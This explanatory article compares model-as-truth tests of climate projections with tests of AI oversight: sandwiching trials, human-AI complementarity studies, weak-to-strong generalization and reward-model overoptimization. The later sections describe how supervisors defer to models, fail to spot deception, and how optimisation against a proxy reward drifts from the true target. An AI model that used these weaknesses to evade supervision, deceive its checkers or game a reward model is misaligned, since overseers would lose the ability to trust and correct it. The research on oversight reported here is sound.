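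The developers grouped models into families by the first four letters of their names, which is rather crude. It puts the British models HadGEM3 and UKESM1 in different families, although UKESM1 is built on HadGEM3. When the developers held one out, the other's simulated future could stay in the training data, which should have made the test easier.

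## What a passed test cannot show when all models share an error

In all the tests described so far, a climate model took the place of the Earth, so the scores measure how well climate models predict one another. If all the models share an error, the held-out model has it too, and the test can't detect it. This is the main objection to model-as-truth tests.

### An error that cancels out

Suppose each of N models projects a common value plus an independent error of its own, and these errors have variance v. In a leave-one-out test, the average of the other N − 1 models predicts the held-out model. Both contain the common value, so it cancels when the researcher subtracts one from the other. What remains is the held-out model's own error, with variance v, and the error of the average, with variance v/(N − 1). The expected squared error in the test is therefore

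v(1 + 1/(N − 1))

The Earth has a deviation of its own, also with variance v, but it differs from the common value by a further shared error b. When the researcher uses all N models to predict the Earth, the expected squared error is

v(1 + 1/N) + b²

The first formula doesn't contain b, so the test gives the same result whether the shared error is zero or ten degrees. The table uses 20 models and v = 0.25, which is a standard deviation of 0.5 °C. The last column assumes that the errors follow bell curves and that the researcher sets a 90% range from the test results.

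| Shared error b (°C) | Typical error in the test (°C) | Typical error for the Earth (°C) | Chance that the 90% range contains the Earth's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 74% |
| 1.0 | 0.51 | 1.12 | 38% |

Adding more models hardly helps. With a thousand models and a shared error of 0.5 °C, the test gives an estimated error of 0.50 °C, but the real error is still 0.71 °C. Removing near-copies doesn't solve the problem either, because models from unrelated groups can leave out the same process.

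This algebra describes the plain average. Constraint methods have a further weakness because they rely on a relation between past and future that all the models may have wrong. The models likely share such an error in the tropical Pacific.

### The Pacific pattern

Over the past 45 years, the eastern tropical Pacific and part of the Southern Ocean have cooled while most of the world has warmed. The western tropical Pacific has warmed strongly. CMIP models simulate more uniform warming, slightly stronger in the east.

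Planton, Vialard and colleagues (2026) found in *Internal Variability Insufficient to Explain Recent Equatorial Pacific Trends* that fewer than 1% of simulations from the latest generation of models reproduce the growing contrast between the western and eastern Pacific. This could be because the simulated Pacific fluctuates less than the real one, as the models rarely produce extreme El Niño events, in which the contrast almost disappears for a time. Correcting for this statistically raised the share of matching simulations only to about 5%. Planton and colleagues consider it very unlikely that natural variability alone explains the trend.

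Because the choice of years could also affect the comparison, Byrne, Seager and Smerdon (2026), in *CMIP6 models cannot capture long-term forced changes in the tropical Pacific*, examined every trend of twenty years or longer between 1870 and 2024, using five observational datasets and 337 CMIP6 runs. The models could not match many of the long trends, especially the recent ones. The models that did match had too much internal variability, which hid that they responded to greenhouse gases in the wrong direction. A model can therefore match the record because two of its errors offset each other.

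Scientists still disagree about the cause. Jiang, Seager and Cane separated a natural oscillation from a second pattern that has grown steadily since the mid-1950s, which they interpret as the ocean's response to carbon dioxide (Aronsohn, 2025, *A Climate Change Signal in the Tropical Pacific*). Experiments with one climate model suggest that such a response may not last. In these experiments, the tropical Pacific first warms more slowly than its surroundings, and the east warms more than the west only later (Max Planck Institute for Meteorology, *Researchers Identify Three Phases of Climate Change in the Tropical Pacific*).

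Two results from 2026 point to specific faults in the models. Many models produce a false band of rain south of the equator. Wills and DiNezio (2026), in *Pacific Warming Pattern Discrepancy Linked to Spurious Rainband in Climate Models*, found that models with less of this fault have warming patterns closer to the observed one. In the second result, ICON, a model with a grid of 5 km in the ocean and 10 km in the atmosphere, reproduced the observed pattern. The Max Planck Institute for Meteorology, in *New Generation of Climate Models Sheds First Light on Long-Standing Pacific Puzzle*, calls this the first success of its kind. The fine grid resolves ocean eddies a few tens of kilometres wide, which carry heat towards Antarctica. In the simulation, this transport weakens as the climate warms, the Southern Ocean cools, and winds and low clouds spread the cooling to the eastern tropical Pacific.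 The team does not yet know which features of ICON matter most or whether they change projections.

### Why the pattern matters for future warming

Low clouds over the cool eastern Pacific reflect sunlight. When the west warms and the east stays cool, more of these clouds form and global warming slows. If the east later warms, the clouds thin out and warming speeds up, so a slow past trend can be a poor guide to future warming.

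Armour, Proistosescu and colleagues (2024), in *Sea-surface temperature pattern effects have slowed global warming*, tested how much a shared model error affects a common constraint on climate sensitivity. Across 59 CMIP5 and CMIP6 models, those that warm faster over 1981–2014 tend to have higher sensitivity. Under this relationship, the observed warming rate of 0.18 °C per decade implies a sensitivity of 2.7 °C, with a 90% range of 1.5 to 3.9 °C.

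Armour and colleagues next ran the atmospheric parts of eight models with the observed sea temperatures. The sensitivity that governed warming in those years fell to an average of 2.1 °C. It changed little in the models with low long-term sensitivity and dropped substantially in the others. They then estimated how fast each complete model would have warmed with the correct ocean pattern. All eight estimates were near the observed rate, and little of the correlation between past warming and sensitivity remained. The average correction was 0.05 or 0.09 °C per decade, depending on the method. Simulations with a simpler energy model supported the result, as did runs of one full model in which realistic southern winds or Antarctic meltwater pushed the ocean towards the observed pattern.

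They conclude that the constraint is biased low and that recent warming provides very little information about climate sensitivity. Earlier studies had found similar constraints with CMIP5 and CMIP6, which made the result seem robust, but this agreement couldn't reveal the error because both generations of models miss the Pacific pattern.

The finding also matters for ClimWIP, because half of its evidence was the temperature trend over almost the same years. Its weights lowered the projected warming, and some of that reduction may come from the Pacific pattern, an effect that the test on CMIP5 models could not have detected.

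How much extra warming to expect depends on whether the pattern lasts. *Greater committed warming after accounting for the pattern effect* estimates the warming that present greenhouse gases and other influences will eventually cause. Accounting for the pattern raises the best estimate from 1.31 °C to over 2 °C, although the figure is sensitive to the choice of ocean dataset. A lasting pattern would slow global warming for longer but would also have regional effects. Seager, quoted by Aronsohn, expects it to favour drying in southwestern North America and East Africa, and more tropical cyclones in the Atlantic.

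### Whether a sound method can fail

The Pacific example shows why a method can pass a model-as-truth test and still lack real-world skill. The five-model example without model F shows the same thing, and also raises doubt about Abramowitz and colleagues' view that passing is necessary.

A straight line fitted to the past trends and future warming of models A, B, C and D is never wrong by more than 0.1 °C in a leave-one-out test. But the Earth might resemble C, with an underlying trend of 0.20 °C per decade and a future warming of 3.4 °C, while a temporary ocean pattern has slowed the observed trend to 0.15 °C per decade. The line would then predict 2.5 °C of warming, which is 0.9 °C too low.

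A second researcher knows about the slowdown and adds 0.05 to the past trend before using the line. The new prediction for the Earth, 3.4 °C, is correct. But the method is wrong by 0.8 to 1.0 °C in every round of the leave-one-out test, because none of the models has a slowdown to correct.

| Method | Largest error in the test (°C) | Error for the Earth (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| Line without correction | 0.1 | 0.9 |
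| Line with correction | 1.0 | Almost 0 |

So a sound method can fail the test because the stand-in truths are unrealistic. Failure still counts against a method that relies only on information from the ensemble, as simple weighting does. If such a method can't predict models similar to those it learned from, there is little reason to trust its predictions for the real Earth. Failure is weaker evidence against a method that uses outside knowledge of an error the models share.

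Developers could use this to excuse any bad score, so they should have to justify it. The second researcher could state before the test that the correction will make every prediction about 0.9 °C too high, then check that it does. The researcher could test the rest of the method with the correction turned off. Testing the correction itself requires stand-in truths that contain the pattern, such as the adjusted runs that Armour and colleagues used or future simulations with ICON.

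### Testing on the real Earth

Only a comparison with something other than the models can reveal a shared error. The most direct test is to hold out the later part of the observed record, but that record is short and provides only one Earth. With the 20 models from the first table, the Earth would typically lie 0.5 °C from their average even without a shared error. A researcher could rule out chance at the usual 5% level only if the gap exceeded about 1 °C. A shared error of 0.5 °C would produce a gap that large only about one time in six. Testing more regions and variables helps, but errors across them are often related.

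A hold-out test can also favor the wrong method. If the Pacific pattern slowed warming in both the fitting years and the test years, a method that wrongly attributes the slowdown to low climate sensitivity will predict the test years well. Its predictions will fail when the pattern changes, which may be decades later.

Past climates include larger changes than the modern record. Armour and colleagues suggest that past climates may be a more useful test of long-term warming, and cite the cooling at the height of the last ice age as evidence against very high sensitivity. But scientists have to infer ancient temperatures from evidence such as the chemistry of sediments, and the ice-age world had vast ice sheets and a different pattern of ocean temperatures. A model could simulate that climate correctly and still be wrong about clouds in a warmer one. Abramowitz and colleagues also note that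 researchers have made only limited use of past climates to weight or select models.

### Putting the shared error into the statistics

Some statisticians include the shared error in the projection itself. *On constraining projections of future climate using observations and simulations* (Sansom, Stephenson and Bracegirdle, 2019) treats both the models and the Earth as scattered around a "representative" model, with the Earth's standard deviation κ times that of the models. Setting κ = 1 treats the Earth as another model, while a larger κ allows for processes that every model lacks.

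They can't estimate κ for the future because nobody has observed the future, and even for the past they would need an extremely long record. They therefore adopt 1.2, a value other statisticians had suggested for surface temperature. The extra variance is (κ² − 1)v, so for models with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, a κ of 1.2 allows for a typical shared error of 0.33 °C. A typical shared error of 0.5 °C would require a κ of 1.41.

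Sansom and colleagues applied the framework to Arctic winters with 13 CMIP5 models, one from each centre. Including historical observations lowered the projected warming by up to 3 °C in the far north of Canada and narrowed the uncertainty by 20–30% around the ice edge. The models passed a leave-one-out check almost everywhere, which supports the assumption that they are interchangeable with one another, but the check can't show whether 1.2 is large enough.

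Scaling the models' spread also gives the least protection where the models agree most closely. In the example with A, B, C and D, the line's typical error in the test is 0.08 °C. Multiplying that by 1.2 gives about 0.09 °C, but the error for the Earth was 0.9 °C. An earlier version of the framework, by other statisticians, added a fixed amount of uncertainty to guard against this, but someone still has to choose the amount.

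The framework also assumes that past and future are related in the same way on Earth as in the models. Sansom and colleagues accept this only where the relation has a physical explanation. The rule is sensible, but the link between recent warming and climate sensitivity also has a sound physical explanation, and the Pacific pattern still biased that link.

The later paper *Towards reliable projections of global mean surface temperature* (Sansom, Cummins and colleagues, 2022) mentions the objection that shared limitations leave "only limited confidence" in perfect model tests. Its method passed such a test, and its main projections use κ = 1, which adds no allowance for a shared error. The paper reports that changing κ made surprisingly little difference. But a larger κ widens the starting assumptions about the Earth without moving their centre, so it may not correct an error that pushes every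 model in the same direction.

A simpler approach is to widen the final range by judgement. In its Fifth Assessment Report, the IPCC took the range that covered 90% of the CMIP5 models' global warming projections and called it only "likely", or at least 66% probable. If the probability is exactly 66% and the errors follow a bell curve, this has the same effect as a κ of about 1.7. Such a range would look underconfident in a leave-one-out test, because it would contain the held-out model more often than stated. A researcher who narrowed it to improve the score would remove the protection against shared error. Widening the range doesn't move the best estimate, so it doesn't correct the bias.

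### What philosophers of science add

In *When Climate Models Agree* (2011), the philosopher Wendy Parker considered several arguments for trusting a prediction because today's models agree on it, and found that none succeeds in general. Agreement would be stronger evidence if scientists could show that at least one model in the ensemble was likely to be right about the prediction, but for most interesting predictions they can't.

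Roman Frigg, Leonard Smith and David Stainforth criticised a practice even closer to the model-as-truth test in *An assessment of the foundational assumptions in high-resolution climate projections* (2015). They examined UKCP09, a set of detailed official climate projections for the United Kingdom. Its developers estimated their main model's error partly from its distance to other climate models, using those models as substitutes for the real world. Frigg and colleagues object that when the models share errors, this distance is weak evidence of how far the main model is from the truth. Their objection has the same basis as the algebra above, but they go further and conclude that the detailed local probabilities are not trustworthy enough for decisions.

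Christoph Baumberger, Reto Knutti and Gertrude Hirsch Hadorn are less pessimistic in *Building confidence in climate model projections* (2017). They argue that three things can together make a reasonable case that a model is adequate for long-term projections: a good fit to observations, agreement with other models, and support from background knowledge such as well-tested physics. Fit and agreement aren't enough to establish adequacy, and even all three together don't guarantee it. A passed model-as-truth test could be part of such a case, and a known shared error like the Pacific pattern would count against it.

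In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (2026), the economist Charles Manski proposes that planners keep several credible models rather than combine them, and treat each as possibly correct. For each policy, they calculate how much worse the result would be under each model than the result of the best policy for that model. They then choose the policy whose largest shortfall is smallest. This avoids false precision about which model is right, but if all the models share an error, the real climate may lie outside the set. A planner could reduce that risk by adding a case that none of the models produces, such as a rapid warming of the eastern Pacific after decades of cooling.

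## Testing AI oversight with non-experts and a later expert check

Unlike climate scientists, researchers who test AI oversight can, for many tasks, find experts who know the right answer. In sandwiching, non-experts supervise a model, and experts then grade how well they did.

The AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed this test in 2021. It is called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of the non-experts and that of the experts. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) explains it with one of Cotra's examples. In it, a language model has been trained on more medical research than any doctor has read, but also on outdated studies and uninformed posts from social media. People with no medical training try to get only sound advice from it. They may question or retrain the model however they like, but may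 not ask a doctor or consult the medical literature. Doctors judge the result afterwards.

The non-experts, like the supervisors of future systems, have no sure way to check the model. But in the test, the doctors can catch bad advice before anyone follows it.

### The inner and outer loops

1. Choose a task that the model could do better than the non-experts, but which it does clearly worse than the experts when someone simply asks it.
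2. Give the non-experts an oversight technique and let them supervise the model. They get no help from the experts, including anything the experts have already written.
3. Let them keep trying until they are convinced that the model does the task reliably.
4. Ask the experts to grade the outcome. Ideally, they compare it with the same model after careful supervision by experts.
5. Revise the technique and start again, or stop and report how often it fails and how harmful the failures would be.

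Bowman and colleagues call the non-experts' attempts the inner loop, and the expert grading and revision the outer loop. The goal is a technique that lets non-experts succeed on the first attempt, without feedback from the outer loop. It should work on many tasks and with increasingly capable models, because future supervisors may have no experts to correct them.

Each pass through the outer loop also gives the researchers some of the experts' knowledge. After several revisions, a good grade may only mean that the technique now suits this task, just as a weighting method can suit only the climate models used to tune it. A fair test of how well the technique works on a first attempt therefore needs a new task.

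### The first trial

Bowman and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, ran the first trial with a chat assistant and two sets of multiple-choice questions. One set, MMLU, comes largely from practice tests for school, university and professional exams. The other, QuALITY, asks about stories of around 5,000 words. The assistant received the whole story, but participants had only five minutes per question, which was not enough time to read it all.

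Five people worked on each set. They answered 100 questions with the model's help and then a different 100 without it. The oversight technique was plain conversation, in which participants could ask the model anything and restart the chat to see whether it gave the same answer.

The table gives the results for four of the five participants in each group. Calibration error is the average gap, in percentage points, between how confident people were and how often they were right. In the weighted vote, confident participants count for more.

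| | Exam questions: accuracy | Exam questions: calibration error | Stories: accuracy | Stories: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 57% | 6 | 49% | 17 |
| Participants alone, weighted vote | 66% | 10 | 50% | 15 |
| Model, asked directly | 57% | 6 | 59% | 7 |
| Model, best prompting | 66% | 16 | 67% | 17 |
| Participants with model | 75% | 12 | 77% | 7 |
| Participants with model, weighted vote | 78% | 18 | 86% | 11 |
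| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | – | 94% | – |

Assisted participants did better than unaided participants and the model on both sets. With only 100 questions, chance could easily move a score of 75% by up to about four points, so the ten-point lead over the model is probably real but not precisely measured.

The participants' notes suggest how they did it. For exam questions, they learned to trust the model's facts but not its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning, and they often asked about each answer option separately. For the stories, they asked the model for a quotation and then searched the text for it.

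The group's overconfidence is more worrying. On 84 of the exam questions, its combined confidence reached the maximum of 99%, but only 81% of those answers were right. These included about 16 of the group's 22 wrong exam answers. On the stories, about 11 of the 14 wrong answers came with maximum confidence. In a full sandwiching test, the non-experts stop when they are convinced, so they would have left most of these errors in place.

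### What the simplifications change

Bowman and colleagues relaxed Cotra's design by keeping the model fixed, so participants could talk to it but not retrain it or look inside it. This makes a failure less informative, since a stronger technique might have succeeded. A success is still quite informative, because it shows that people can get better answers from the model than it gives when asked directly. But it doesn't produce a model that would give those answers without a person's help.

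The trial also used answer keys in place of experts. This made grading cheap and objective, but it limited the trial to questions with one clear answer. Such questions are common on the web, so the model had probably been trained on similar ones. The trial did not measure how well experts could have supervised the model. The 90% for exam questions is the benchmark developers' guess at what a committee of experts would score.

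Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, a departure that may matter more. This let them learn which strategies worked, but their scores improved by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the assisted questions. The feedback also meant they never had to decide for themselves whether their method was reliable, which is the hardest part of real oversight. Even with this help, they were overconfident.

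Bowman and colleagues also excluded one participant from each group. Without the model, one scored 84% on the exam questions and the other scored 89% on the stories, well above the model's best results. The researchers couldn't fully rule out cheating, but thought that one was unusually good at trivia and the other at speed-reading. The exclusion follows from the design, which requires supervisors who know less than the model, and it has little effect on the main result. If both had scored the same with help as without it, including them would have reduced the average gain from 18 to 15 points on exam questions and from 28 to 23 on stories. However, without their results, readers can't tell whether the model's help makes the best reviewers worse.

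Another weakness is that the exam questions tested oversight of a more capable system less well than the stories did. The table shows that when the unaided participants voted as a group on these questions, they did as well as the model with the best prompting.

### Checking the model or deferring to it

Assisted people can score higher than the model without catching it in a mistake, by answering the questions they know and accepting the model's answer to the rest. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data from the first trial and found signs of this. On exam questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one. If they had succeeded mainly by cross-examining the model, one might expect more messages before right answers, although harder questions also lead to longer conversations.

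A simple calculation shows how much participants could gain just by deferring to the model. Someone who knows 43% of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest will score 57%, like the unaided participants. If this person takes the model's answer instead of guessing, and the model is right on 57% of those questions, the score rises to 76%, almost exactly the assisted participants' score. For the stories, the same calculation gives 72%, but participants scored 77%, so they may have done some real checking. The length of the conversation made no difference on the stories.

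This strategy works only while people know things the model doesn't. Recchia and colleagues therefore chose subjects that few participants would know: surgery and other medical topics, two areas of law, and Lojban, an artificial language. They recruited 192 people online and gave each four questions with two possible answers. When asked directly, the model answered exactly three of the four correctly, and participants knew it was usually but not always right. Participants answered each question, talked to the model and then answered again.

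Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but always accepting the model's original answer would have given 75%. Participants gave the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's original answer was wrong. In the other 576 cases, where the original answer was right, they rejected it about 100 times, so they introduced more errors than they corrected. Some of the corrections also needed little skill, because in 20 of the 72 cases the model supported the correct answer during the conversation.

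Half the participants also read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This helped them when the model's original answer was wrong, but did not significantly improve their overall accuracy.

#### More time and access to the web

In a second study, Recchia and colleagues gave people much better conditions. They hired 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 questions and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. Subject experts had written or helped adapt the questions and verified the answers. Every participant saw GPT-4's answers, 75% of which were right, and half also received research suggestions from the model.

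| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 75% |
| People who saw GPT-4's answer | 74% |
| People who also saw its research suggestions | 73% |
| Ten people with web search only | 73% |

Doing research made people more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. An incorrect answer is often partly true, and someone who confirms the true part may come to trust the whole answer. Experts considered only about 40% of the research suggestions likely to help.

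Only ten people worked without AI, but their result casts doubt on the design. With web access they were about as accurate as the model, so they were no longer clearly less capable than it. Two of them scored about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 participants who had seen the model's answers. Experimenters should therefore measure non-experts' ability under the conditions of the actual test, including any web access, extra time or voting.

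Recchia and colleagues suggest a demanding baseline for future tests, in which the model argues for the answer it favours and the person only reads the argument. In 2025 they knew of no published test in which an oversight technique using human judges had beaten this baseline with a modern frontier model.

#### Little room left to improve on the model

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) measured how much non-experts could still add to a newer model, GPT-5-mini. More than 420 people recruited online answered questions about general knowledge, science, long texts and possible deception by an AI system. The people's majority vote was right on 50% of the 952 test questions, and the model was right on 69%. A rule that used the human answer only when confidence ratings favoured it reached 69.3%, a gain of about four questions.

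People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so even a perfect rule for choosing between them would have reached only about 78% accuracy. The model's confidence predicted its errors poorly, and no better than chance on the questions about deception.

Xu and colleagues also tried showing people the model's two most likely answers on questions where it was unsure. Human accuracy rose from 28% to 38%, about the same as the model's own. The gain was 17 points where the model was right and 5 points where it was wrong, and the smaller gain could have been chance. Another technique divided each question into smaller ones. It helped with long texts but not with deception, because the model divided up the subject of the conversation. For example, it turned a suspicious chat about gardening into a set of questions about gardening, with none about whether the AI was behaving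 suspiciously.

These participants were not specialists, and GPT-5-mini is far from the strongest model available. People like them could probably contribute even less when working with stronger models.

### Trials on professional work

Supervisors may do better when the model points them to evidence they can check. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, tested this on debt cases in Los Angeles. In a default judgment, a court rules for the creditor because the debtor hasn't responded, but someone still has to check that the claim meets the legal requirements. The AI assistant recommended a decision on each requirement and highlighted the relevant passages in the case files.

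The researchers had 66 law students review cases with or without the assistant. Those with it were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster on the average requirement. The gains were largest where students had to search many documents, and there they made up to 62% fewer errors. This fits the results from the QuALITY stories, where participants could also check a quotation against the text.

Lawyers and court staff developed the guidelines for the reference answers. Three trained law students independently applied them to each case, and the majority answer became the reference. These students had much the same education as the people being tested, so their advantage came from training, careful instructions and voting. They also spent an average of 14 minutes per case, whereas the court's own attorneys have about four.

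Voting can make such labels quite reliable. On one requirement, two annotators agreed in 90% of cases. If their errors were independent, each was wrong about 5% of the time, and a majority vote of three would be wrong less than 1% of the time. Voting would not correct a mistake in the guidelines, however, because all three annotators would follow it.

The trial shows that the assistant helps reviewers. It is weaker evidence that the reviewers oversee the assistant, because students could become more accurate by accepting good recommendations. To test for oversight, researchers have to compare the assisted students with the assistant alone and look at the cases where its recommendation was wrong.

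#### Specifying what the model should build

People may also fail as supervisors because they can't say precisely what they want. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) tested a technique to help users express what they want in website design. The user starts with a short request, such as a site for sharing recipes. The system divides the project into small decisions and asks the user to choose or rank options, with "don't know" and "don't care" also allowed as answers. It adapts later questions to earlier answers, then writes a detailed requirements document.

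The researchers based 37 hidden target documents on real websites. They scored each result by the share of the target's requirements that it met.

| Model writing the document | Coding tool, no conversation | Free conversation | Structured questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 50% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 57% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46% | 36% | 55% |

Zhou and colleagues highlight a 54% improvement for Gemini over free conversation. Compared with the coding tool alone, Gemini's gain is 19% and Claude's is less than 4%.

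In the main test, one language model stood in for the non-expert user and another stood in for the expert, grading the documents. The simulated user could see the hidden target, so it knew what it wanted in far more detail than most real customers do. The test therefore measures how well the questions draw out what the user already wants, but gives little evidence about whether a non-expert would notice a serious flaw in the finished site. The researchers also hired one real non-expert, who completed ten cases with GPT-5, and the score again rose as the person answered more questions.

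Zhou and colleagues also trained a model to ask better questions. Rewarding it only for avoiding "don't care" replies raised the score from 52.7% to 53.6%. Adding a reward for matching the hidden target raised the score to 55.9%. Most of the gain therefore came from information that a sandwiching test should withhold until the end.

### Choosing a task when experts no longer outperform the model

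Models now match or beat specialists in many fields, so experts who are clearly better than the model are getting harder to find. If the experts are no better, they may mark supervisors down for being right. Suppose 5% of the experts' answers are wrong. A supervisor who is always right scores 95%, while one who makes the same mistakes as the experts scores 100%. Once the model's error rate is close to the experts', the test can't distinguish good oversight from agreement with the experts.

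The model also has to make enough mistakes for supervisors to catch. Xu and colleagues dropped one set of factual questions from their main analysis because GPT-5-mini answered about 98% of them correctly. On the 180 test questions in that set, it made only about three mistakes.

A researcher can start with a small pilot that measures the non-experts, the model and the reference separately. The non-experts should work under the same conditions as in the main test, and the model should get the best available prompting. Several experts can check the reference by answering the same questions independently and then discussing any disagreements. If either gap is small, the researcher needs a different task or a better reference.

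Using an older or smaller model is the easiest way to restore the gap between model and experts, and it keeps Cotra's design intact. But a technique that works on this model may fail on a stronger one that makes fewer obvious mistakes. Recchia and colleagues point out that many of their successful participants caught the model contradicting itself. Looking for contradictions would not work on a model that is consistently wrong or that deceives people competently.

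Researchers can also give the people who make the reference more time or information instead of looking for people with more expertise. The reference readers for the QuALITY stories were ordinary educated adults who had time to read the whole text. Current models can read a long document in seconds, so extra reading time may no longer be enough. The reference may then need evidence that neither the model nor the supervisor receives, such as the later outcome of a case.

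Alternatively, the experimenter can choose the right answer before the test begins, as Zhou and colleagues did with their hidden documents, or might plant an error in a long program and see whether supervisors find it. This way, the experimenter knows the answer however capable the model is, but planted errors may be easier or harder to find than the ones models make themselves.

Some questions span so many specialities that no single expert can answer them. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes asking specialists only which options are wrong. For example, a cardiologist may be unable to name a patient's disease but still know that it isn't a heart condition.

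Such partial answers are enough to estimate a model's accuracy. In the simplest case, each question has four options, and a specialist rules out one of the three wrong ones at random. When the model answers wrongly, there is a one-in-three chance that it picked the ruled-out option. If it picks the ruled-out option on 10% of the questions, it is therefore wrong on about 30%, and its accuracy is about 70%. In this example, the estimate would need almost four times as many questions to be as precise as one based on full answers. The method also requires specialists to choose at random which wrong option to rule out. If they mostly rule out obviously wrong options, the model will rarely have chosen them, and its accuracy will look too high.

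When no reference is clearly better than the model, researchers can still compare the results of specialists and non-experts who use the same technique. If the technique makes up for missing knowledge, the two groups should reach similar answers. But they would also do so if both simply accepted what the model told them, so the researchers should include some questions that they know the model gets wrong.

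## Testing AI oversight with hidden labels and stronger models as the reference

Expert graders are slow, expensive and increasingly hard to find. Many researchers therefore use questions whose answers they already hold, and hide those answers until the experiment is over. A language model can often replace the human supervisor as well, which lets them repeat the test thousands of times. Four designs are common:

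| Design | What the experimenter hides | From whom | What the experimenter scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak-to-strong training | The true labels | The large model in training | The large model's accuracy on true labels |
| Gold reward model | The gold model's scores, apart from a set of comparisons | The proxy and the model optimised against it | The gold score after optimisation |
| Debate with a hidden text | The text and the right answer | The judge | The judge's accuracy |
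| Easy-to-hard training | Solutions to the hard problems | The model in training | Accuracy on the hard problems |

### Weak-to-strong training

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI asked whether a weak supervisor can train a far more capable model. They used a small language model in place of a person supervising a superhuman system. The test has three steps.

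1. Fine-tune a small model on true labels, which means training an existing model further on one task. Then let it label new examples. Some of its labels will be wrong.
2. Fine-tune a large model, the student, on the small model's labels alone.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on true labels. Its score is the ceiling, an estimate of what the large model could do with perfect supervision.

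The experimenter scores all three models on true labels and calculates the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

If the small supervisor model scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap. A student that copied all of its supervisor's answers, including the mistakes, would score 60% and recover none of the gap.

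To do better than its supervisor, the student has to disagree with it and be right more often than wrong when it does. On questions with two options, a student could gain those 15 points by disagreeing on 25% of the questions, if it is right on 20% and wrong on 5%. Burns and colleagues suggest that training on faulty labels can produce this because the large model has already learned much about the task in earlier training, so the labels mainly have to indicate which task to do. They also found that larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones did.

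The results varied widely by task:

| Task | Gap recovered with plain training | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | A training term that reinforces the student's own confident predictions |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, up to more than 40% when the models were closer in size | Passing the labels through models of intermediate size |
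| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Extra training on the text of the answers, without the preferences |

The confidence term had the largest effect. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median share of the gap recovered on the language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%. But no technique worked on every task. The weak result for preferences is the most worrying, because developers use models of human preferences to train chatbots.

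Hidden labels can still influence a result through the experimenter's choices. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student often improved at first and then began to fit the supervisor's errors. Stopping training at the best point would have added about 15 percentage points to the gap recovered on the language questions, but finding that point requires the true labels. Burns and colleagues call this use of the labels "cheating" and don't count it as a valid method. They also checked their techniques against true labels many times during development, much as a climate researcher might tune a weighting method on the models that later test it. To limit the labels' influence, they kept their largest model and about half of the language datasets out of this process.

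*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives similar warnings based on theory. It derives limits on the student's error and concludes that the supervisor needs to be accurate and well calibrated, and that the student should not train on the supervisor's labels for too long.

#### Reading the gap recovered

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) still uses the same three steps and formula. The measure becomes unstable when the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling model is small. If the supervisor scores 88% and the ceiling model 90%, a student that scores 89% recovers half the gap. A one-point error in the student's score would change that result to 0% or 100%. Papers should therefore report the three scores as well as the ratio.

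A result for one gap between supervisor and student may also not hold for a wider one. In an image-recognition test, *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) found that the share of the gap recovered fell steadily as the gap widened. Burns and colleagues found the same tendency in chess, but on the language questions larger students recovered more.

They also list ways in which their test differs from the real problem. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say, so a model that people supervise may learn to give the answer a person would give, even when it knows a better one. The large models in the test had no comparable practice at imitating small models. Their training text also contained human answers to similar questions, whereas future models will have no superhuman answers to learn from. Both differences would make the test results look too encouraging.

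To check whether a model must have seen human answers beforehand to outperform its supervisor, the team used AlexNet, an old image-recognition network, to supervise a newer model that had learned from images without labels. The newer model still did clearly better than AlexNet, so seeing human answers beforehand isn't essential, at least for recognising images. The team also proposed a more realistic test, in which third-grade children supervise the strongest models.

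### A "gold" reward model in place of people

Burns and colleagues measured how well a student predicts preferences, but they did not use its predictions to train a chatbot. Developers routinely train chatbots this way. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the chatbot is trained to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Because the reward model is only a proxy for people's judgement, the chatbot may learn to give answers that score well but that people dislike.

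Measuring this with human judges would take a huge number of comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced the judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. The researchers used this "gold" model to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller proxy models on most of these comparisons, optimised answers against each proxy, and scored the results with the gold model. This is the AI design closest to the climate tests that treat one model's output as reality, because the gold model's output defines the truth and the method being tested is given only a sample of it.

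They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the chatbot writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the chatbot itself to raise the proxy's score. For both, the researchers measured how far the answers had moved from the original chatbot's by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n sampling it is ln n − (n − 1)/n. If d is the square root of the divergence, the gain in gold score R follows these curves:

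Best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

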